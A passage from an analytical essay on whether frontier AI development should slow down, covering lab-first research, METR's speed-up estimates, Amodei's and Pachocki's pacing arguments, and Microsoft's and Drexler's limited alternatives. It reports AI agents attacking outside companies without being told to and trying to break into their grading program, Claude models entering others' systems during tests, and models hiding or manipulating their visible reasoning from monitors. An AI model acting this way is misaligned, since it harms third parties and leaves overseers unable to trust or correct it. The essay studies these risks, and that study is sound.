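He described this alternative more fully in a 2026 conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026). Ideally, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas, tested the technology rigorously and understood each step. He thought AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later". Meanwhile, researchers would have turned parts of the work into specialised systems so that people could benefit from AI before AGI arrived.

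This is slower and more open than SSI's approach. Governments pay for CERN, and its founding convention requires it to make its results public. SSI has private investors and publishes almost nothing.

Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, so his alternative of keeping the science in the laboratory longer would have delayed it until around 2040. Ten years is longer than most of the optimal delays in Bostrom's model. Hassabis could reply that specialised systems would save many of the people who would otherwise die during the delay, but that depends on how many problems, like protein folding, can be solved without AGI.

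*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives three conditions that make a problem suitable for today's methods: a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear objective that a program can maximise or minimise. Hassabis thinks that many problems qualify, and he said at Stanford that there should be 20 AlphaFolds. But protein folding meets the conditions unusually well. Cancer is many diseases, and no single score would measure a program's progress towards curing them. A shortage of suitable problems and data may have held back projects like AlphaFold as much as the race to sell chatbots did.

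Hassabis blames chatbots for ending the slower approach. He had not expected transformers to learn language so well from internet text alone, without acting in the world. Their success gave companies a product to sell, which the companies could improve with engineering and money. DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in a September 2022 paper but did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, so withholding Sparrow did not keep chatbots in the laboratory.

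He calls the result a prisoners' dilemma. Every company wants to avoid a catastrophe, but one that takes longer to make its system safe loses ground to one that does not. He wants governments to help by setting rules that can change as quickly as the technology.

CERN is an awkward model for a joint AGI project because a start-up cannot build a rival to its particle collider, whereas DeepMind began work on AGI with a couple of million dollars. Few organisations can now afford to build a frontier model, so a joint project would have fewer potential rivals than in 2010. But those organisations now have customers and shareholders who would object.

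Hassabis also sees benefits in the commercial race. At Stanford he said that almost anyone can now use roughly what the leading laboratories have, only a few months later, which he called "unheard of". He had found AI hugely popular with young people in India, who see a chance to use tools they once would have had to go to Silicon Valley for. In the conversation with Manyika, a Google executive, he granted that building first and asking questions later is "amazing for progress", though he prefers the scientific method for a technology this consequential.

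Hassabis runs one of the competing companies. Its continued releases are consistent with his account of the dilemma, in which nobody gains by stopping alone, but they also mean he has given up very little despite his regret.

### DeepMind before the chatbots

DeepMind's first decade is the closest thing to a trial of the laboratory-first approach. In 2010 its founders offered investors a business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and Hassabis recalls that "people were quite confused."

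DeepMind's founders took no salaries and started with Pong, the simplest of the old Atari games. Their program received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen and was not told where the ball was. For months it lost 21–0, without winning a point. The money was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether they had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, then several, and then whole games. It combined a neural network, which found patterns in the pixels, with reinforcement learning, which used those patterns to learn what to do. A company with customers would have struggled to justify those months of work, because nobody would pay for a program that played Pong.

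Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Millions of people watched a powerful AI that none of them could buy. This partly answers Sutskever's worry, since a laboratory can show people AI without selling it. But people learn less from watching AI than from using it, and they could learn almost nothing from a Go match about how chatbots would affect schools.

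Hassabis's team began work on AlphaFold as soon as it returned from the match in Seoul. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many for a computer to try one by one. Biologists had determined about 150,000 structures by experiment over several decades, and AlphaFold learned from these which shapes were plausible.

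DeepMind tested AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. AlphaFold came first in 2018, and a redesigned version in 2020 came close to experimental accuracy for about two-thirds of the proteins. DeepMind then predicted the structures of nearly all 200 million known proteins and put them in a free public database. Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

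CASP gave DeepMind a demanding outside check on whether its system worked, which is what Reflection hoped to get from customers. CASP could do this because the experimenters already had the right answers. No one has a similar set of answers for a general-purpose assistant, which has to help people as different as lawyers and teenagers, so its developers have more reason to learn from use.

This work depended on money from private investors at first and, after 2014, from Google, which drew mostly on its advertising business. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Almost all of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of the group. Governments and charities had paid for much of the earlier work on protein structures. Hassabis credits Google's executives with agreeing to give the results away, and doubts that every company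 would have done so.

DeepMind could put science first because its owner already had a very profitable product. Its record is good evidence that researchers with a patient funder can make something extremely useful without selling it, but much weaker evidence that this is the way to superintelligence. AlphaFold does one kind of task, and the more general systems that followed developed from language models, whose success surprised Hassabis.

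### Keeping only the strongest models inside

Chatbots are already in general use, but companies could still keep their strongest models in the laboratory. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. Its sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted training to stop.

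OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right that secrecy is no solution, though it has an interest in arguing this because it sells models. Internal use keeps a model away from customers who would misuse it, but doesn't protect the company from the model, which may be working on the company's own code and computers. Anthropic's February review of Mythos Preview was about this danger. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model.

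An internal-only policy at a company like OpenAI would differ considerably from Sutskever's plan for SSI. SSI has no products, so its researchers have no launch to prepare for. OpenAI would still compete to sell its weaker models, so it would still face commercial pressure, and the public could no longer see its best work.

The policy could also widen the gap between the company and everyone else, because staff could still use each model to build the next one. Suppose the public gets each model six months after staff do. If a new generation takes six months to build, the public is one generation behind. If internal models help cut that to two months, the public is three generations behind, although the delay is the same. If the company never releases its models, the gap keeps growing.

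Outsiders would also know less about what was coming. Customers could not report faults, independent researchers could not run their own tests, and governments would have to rely largely on what the companies told them. The public would lose the quick access that Hassabis values. Sutskever hopes that visibly powerful AI will push governments and competitors to act, but this would be less likely if the most powerful AI were no longer visible.

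A limited release avoids some of these drawbacks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. The public release followed on 9 July. A company could make the same arrangement for a model it never intended to sell, and outsiders could then examine it without the risks of general access. This would not slow the research the company's own staff did with the model. Anyone worried mainly about that research would have to limit internal use as well, or stop the company from training the model.

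## The case that safety research is being outpaced

Some people worry about the research itself as well as the release of its results, and their main concern is its speed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, said the research was going too fast.

### From competition to poorly understood models

The argument begins with competition between companies that sell similar products. Customers tend to move to whichever model is best, so each company gains by finishing its next model sooner, and less time passes between models. But some safety research takes a minimum amount of time. Researchers need a nearly finished model before they can look for its faults. When they find one, they have to work out the cause, try a fix and check that it has removed the fault rather than hidden it. If the next model arrives before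 they are done, they start studying it with more unanswered questions than they had about the last one.

Researchers have measured some steps in this argument and inferred others. They have good measurements of how fast models are improving, though mainly on tasks with clear answers. They infer that competition causes this speed. They also infer the minimum time safety research needs, since nobody has yet understood a frontier model well enough to say how long it takes. The conclusion that safety research is being outpaced has some direct support, most of it about how well developers can monitor their models.

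Safety research can take longer than a company takes to announce its next model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after it released GPT-5.6 to the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

### How fast the models are improving

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as repairing a program until it runs correctly, have clear instructions and a clear test of success.

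The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

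According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The 80% figure complicates the argument about competition. If AI assistance accounts for most of the speed-up, competition for customers is not the direct cause, and a laboratory with no products, such as SSI, could speed up in the same way. Competition still affects whether a company uses the time it saves to test a model for longer or to launch sooner, and a company with rivals has a strong reason to launch sooner.

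Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the removal, and it described the missing evidence in general terms.

Other evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But people still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress clearly accelerated on several measures from 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are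 hard to check.

A single new model can bring a large jump in capability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that would take a person 12 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that was twice the figure for the previous leader, which was only two months old. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most useful in AI research were also getting harder to measure. Safety researchers need to know what a model can do before judging what it might do wrong, so this growing difficulty is a small piece of direct evidence that understanding is falling behind.

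### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei had not always wanted to slow down. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying them to learn how to align later systems seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

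In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He thinks this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

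The other is a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that agents with the same faults and more ability could do much more. He thinks that in six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He also says that less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and other companies.

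He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

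Amodei argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though he does not want to halt training. He says this time would be useful because today's models are capable enough to show researchers how alignment goes wrong.

Anthropic announced further measures on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement and pace the frontier in general. The company itself will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It also delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times'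 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Even if many of those issues were minor, finding so many suggests that the company had been leaving useful safety work undone.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after the November announcement. He thinks the driver should stop.

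Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI is six generations of Claude away from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between a year and a year and a half, which is within the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said would make a great difference. Both totals overstate the delay, because staff can continue the same research with older models during each wait. Anthropic calls its version an experiment and may lengthen it. The wait does give safety researchers a short period when they can use the newest model and their colleagues in capabilities research cannot.

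### Pachocki and the loss of visible reasoning

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a more technical reason. Developers train a model on a limited range of situations and then need it to behave well in new ones. They have no satisfactory theory of when it will, and Pachocki doubts they will have one soon without help from more powerful AI. So they have to watch what their models do, and he thinks being able to check alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves.

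OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It rewards a model for its final results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning. A model that learns to cheat then gains nothing in training by keeping the cheating out of its chain of thought, so a monitor can find it there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers, mainly so that it would never come under pressure to make the reasoning look better.

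Pachocki gives three reasons why this method is becoming less reliable. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning down. And they now reason while talking to people, using tools and working with other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those conversations, which makes it harder to separate the reasoning it leaves alone from the behaviour it corrects.

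The last reason, unlike the other two, is closely tied to products. Customers want an assistant that talks to them and uses their software as it works, and with each such feature, training affects more of the model's reasoning. A laboratory without customers might avoid some of this, but its models would still get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported much the same in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. The agreement matters because the institute, unlike OpenAI, has no models to sell. Monitoring that catches less than it used to can still be better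 than none, and Pachocki hopes to combine it with methods that examine a model's internal workings directly.

He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

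Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment. He does not think researchers as a group should greatly accelerate the field. OpenAI's strategy is therefore an example of the competitive pressure in the argument.

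### Does low risk today mean that safety is keeping up?

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

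If the risk is rated low because of safeguards, a more capable model might be about as safe under the same safeguards. But if it is rated low because the models' abilities are limited, the rating is reassuring only until the models improve, and METR's other assessment suggests that they are improving about twice as fast as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a small review, working only from Anthropic's internal report with no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

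Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up from AI was already questionable when it came out. The company's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, just below the factor of two that Anthropic used as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

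Detection can also lag by months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases in July, but it didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. That case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that customers had been using for about six months by the time the case was found.

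These cases show safety work falling behind at particular companies, while measures of the gap across the field are older and cruder. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 before its planned release, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. If so, shorter testing is not necessarily worse, but automated tests are best at finding faults that people have already anticipated.

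The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled over that period, though from a small base. Counting papers misses research that companies do not publish, and it cannot show how much safety research would be enough.

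The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* in the summer of 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades are a panel's judgement of public information and companies' answers, so they are better for comparing companies than for measuring whether safety is falling behind. None of these three measures tracks the same models as METR's estimate of speed, so nobody can yet use them together to calculate how fast the gap is growing.

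### Stronger models may help safety research

Capability research and safety research often advance together. Pachocki gives two examples. Training on human feedback was crucial both to aligning the first AI assistants and to making them useful, and developers could not monitor a model's reasoning until they had built models that reason. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6. On this view, a company that stopped improving its models would also delay some safety research.

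AI already does safety work that people could not do alone. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 50 years. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

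But safety research keeps up only if AI speeds it up about as much as it speeds up capabilities research. METR estimated the speedup for capabilities research, using evidence mostly from tasks with clear answers. Searching records for signs of a break-in is fairly similar to those tasks, but deciding whether a model has good values or has merely learned to appear to is much less so. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If that remains true, AI will help more with making models capable than with making them trustworthy.

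Using AI for alignment research also requires trusting the AI. A misaligned model could leave faults in its successor, and people would have to check its work as fast as it produces it. This is a reason to give safety researchers the newest model first, as Anthropic's waiting period does.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders need strong, aligned models to repair those systems before attackers get equally strong ones. This is a good reason to use existing models for security, but a weaker reason to train the next one as fast as possible, because attackers will eventually get the same advance. Pachocki himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

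### A company that slows down alone

A company that slows down alone faces the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described, and may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei extends the argument to countries, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause so that alignment research could keep up, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car without a brake pedal, according to Quartz. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported stopping only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. A Council on Foreign Relations article called such a coordinated pause an extremely complex form of arms control.

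Many of the people developing frontier AI would like an agreement. By the end of July, more than 1,100 staff at frontier laboratories had signed a letter saying that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace" AI. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei, Pachocki and senior figures at Google DeepMind and Meta among the signers. This partly answers the objection, because a company that slows down is less likely to fall behind if its rivals also want to slow down. But the letter does not show that the companies would keep to an agreement if one of them saw a chance to win.

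Small delays have been possible without an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July incident led OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic put off its next training run in the autumn, and neither company dropped out of the race. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic could also pause for half of every year and still improve its models as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. It would fall behind companies that had not paused, so an agreement could preserve a lot of progress while removing most of the risk that any one company falls behind.

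### Whether it is too early

A pause could also come too soon. People may not support one until they have seen what powerful AI can do, which is Sutskever's argument for showing it to them gradually. A pause that begins before then might collapse as soon as it requires sacrifices, and governments might find it harder to arrange another. Amodei's bacteria comparison supports the same concern on scientific grounds, since researchers who stop too early have only weak models to study.

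The July incident supports this view in one respect, because it apparently swayed Sam Altman when years of written warnings had not. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of moving fast, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios, he later said companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare.

But waiting for clearer warnings is risky when models improve quickly. A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it before a catastrophe, and faster progress leaves them less time. On Amodei's forecast, less than a year separates an incident that did little damage from one that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can reduce this problem by preparing ways to slow down before the public demands it. For example, it could bring in embedded evaluators early, since they need time to learn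 how the company works and could later verify that it had kept a promise to stop.

### Calling for restraint while racing

Many critics doubt that companies can lead a slowdown of their own work. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including both safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

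Others had made similar complaints. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal was not a genuine call to slow down and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei warned of a commercial race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous, so he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

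Amodei answers this kind of charge in the November essay. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure spreads them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

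Amodei also concedes much of the criticism, acknowledging that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy both its safety practices and its speed. He considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the acceleration. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

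The race to the top probably works better for some practices than for others. A rival can publish a risk report or admit outside evaluators with little delay, and doing so may help it recruit, but copying a 90-day wait would set it back 90 days. Anthropic's choice of 14 days suggests that even a company committed to the race to the top is reluctant to wait that long, so example alone is unlikely to slow the field very much.

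The argument could be right even if Amodei and Pachocki were insincere. They have better access to the evidence than almost anyone, and both warned investors and customers of serious faults in the kind of product they sell. They could also gain from rules that newer companies would find hard to meet. But METR and the UK institute, which have no models to sell, found some of the same problems, so the case that safety is falling behind does not depend on trusting either man.

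Anthropic can shorten its waiting period at any time, and Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns even though any company that slows down first would fall behind. Critics who want to ban building superintelligence and executives who only want to limit the pace of development therefore agree that governments have to be involved. They disagree about how much time safety research needs, and neither side has a measurement that would settle the question.

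## The case for useful AI without superintelligence as the goal

A company can slow down and still be heading for superintelligence. Some critics would instead keep the products and the research but change the goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, would put limits on superintelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler would get the same abilities from many specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent. The computer scientist Cal Newport considers superintelligence a fantasy that makes companies reckless. The signers of a 2025 statement want to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it will be safe.

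### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the computation it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). As those terms changed in November 2025, Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the team's aim as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people.

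Suleyman distinguishes this from an unlimited superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He says no developer or safety researcher he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would control such a system. They would have to keep solving that problem as the system changed. His "humanist" version would be a series of systems for particular kinds of problem, with restricted autonomy and under human control. This is close to what Bostrom called domain-specific superintelligence.

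His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% and ordered more expensive tests. The doctors worked without the colleagues and reference books they would normally consult, so the gap in a real hospital would probably be smaller. Still, a system could be far better than doctors at diagnosis without being able to run a company or design its own successor.

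Other limits concern what a system may do. Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* reports that Suleyman ruled out total autonomy and self-improvement, and The National (2025) reports that he also wants to restrain systems that set their own goals. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us".

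Microsoft turned these ideas into a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company plans to use the final version to guide its models from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main rules. Models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and neither customers nor users can override this. They must keep their reasoning visible, stay within the task an operator sets, and accept correction or shutdown by authorised people. Any other AI system they delegate work to must follow rules at least as strict.

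### Whether the limits can last

The restriction to particular domains already looks weak. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who led the superintelligence team by August 2026, described building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Microsoft would therefore build a general model before specialising it. MAI-DxO also depends on general-purpose language models and got its best score with OpenAI's o3.

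In October, Microsoft announced its own general base model, MAI-Base-2. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computation to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Two months later he forecast that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital office tasks by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, also quotes him predicting "incredible planners" with great judgement. A model like that would not be domain-specific in any ordinary sense, so Microsoft would have to rely on its limits on the model's autonomy and its means of control.

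Suleyman says Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the frontier because leading is so expensive. This lag does little to limit how capable Microsoft's models become, because a company that stays three months behind the leader will reach any dangerous level of ability three months later. If the leader speeds up, the company has to speed up too or fall further behind.

Customers will also push against the limits on autonomy, because an assistant that asks for approval at every step saves them less work than one that finishes the job on its own. Microsoft's rule that a model must stay within its operator's bounds does not help much if the operator asks the model to run the whole accounts department.

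The ban on self-improvement needs a careful definition. It might stop a model from retraining itself but still let Microsoft's engineers use the model to build the next one. Much of the danger Amodei described comes from using models this way, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI. If Microsoft banned such help, it would have trouble staying only three months behind.

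Some of the other rules have clearer drawbacks. Attackers can use software that shows how to exploit a flaw, but defenders also use it to check whether a system is vulnerable. A model that never writes such software is safer to release but less useful to defenders. The rule about visible reasoning is harder to enforce because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, as the UK AI Security Institute found.

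Suleyman accepts that less safe forms of superintelligence may "develop faster and operate more freely", and says companies and governments will have to coordinate. His promise to stop is useful if Microsoft can recognise a runaway system in time, but stopping would not prevent a rival from building one.

### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a different way to get the benefits. Drexler argues that people had wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals, and suggests looking at what developers do, which is build systems that perform tasks for people. He calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but no single system would have to do it all.

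Drexler thinks developers can restrict a system's task without restricting its knowledge. One of his examples is a translation system, which might need to know a great deal about medicine, law and history to choose the right words. It could become better than any human translator, but its job would still be to turn one text into another.

He expects AI to speed up AI research in the same way. One system might write training software while another designs chips and a third tests the results, with people directing the work. The technology as a whole would improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. Agents could be one kind of product among many, but progress would not depend on them.

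Drexler does not claim that this would be safe. Criminals could use the services, companies could make seductive and addictive ones, and someone could use them to build a dangerous agent.

AI in 2026 fits his picture in some ways. Companies sell AI as services, and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page advertises separate models for transcription, reasoning, coding, images and speech. AI also speeds up AI research much as he expected, while staff at OpenAI still set the priorities.

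But the most important products now come from general models. A company can sell the same trained model as a translator, a programmer and a legal assistant, and may change little more than the instructions and tools. Many of these products are also agents, which choose their own steps and may work for hours. Drexler said agents could be products, but they have become much more central than his account required.

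In OpenAI's July incident, the agents had the limited task of scoring well on a test, but this did not limit their methods. Drexler could reply that a well-designed service would also have had restricted access to computers and information, and that these agents evidently did not. His report, which he intended as both advice and a forecast, is therefore more convincing as advice.

### Whether the goal is a mistake

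In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will design far better successors as a story futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid technical details.

Evidence from 2026 counts against much of this. Two days before Newport's post, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also means that the early stages of self-improvement are not just speculation. These results don't prove that superintelligence is near, since a computer can check a proof and METR's estimate covers well-specified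 tasks. But Newport's confidence that current methods cannot lead to superintelligence is hard to justify.

There is better evidence for a narrower doubt, about whether AI can do open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers produced by frontier AI agents. The agents had to do open-ended AI research with no automatic check of whether they had succeeded. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with checkable answers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which matters because a result like this can quickly go out of date.

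Newport's argument about harm does not depend on his being right about what is possible. He thinks people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about damage along the way. He blames this belief for the July incident, and compares OpenAI's experiment to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. He says that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but that OpenAI removed restrictions on its agents and did not contain the agents properly.

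This motive is hard to separate from ordinary competition. Newport mentions that OpenAI may have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares, though he thinks belief in superintelligence matters more. A company that only wanted to sell security software could have run the same careless test. Dropping the goal of superintelligence would remove one reason to take risks, but a company would still need safe ways to run experiments.

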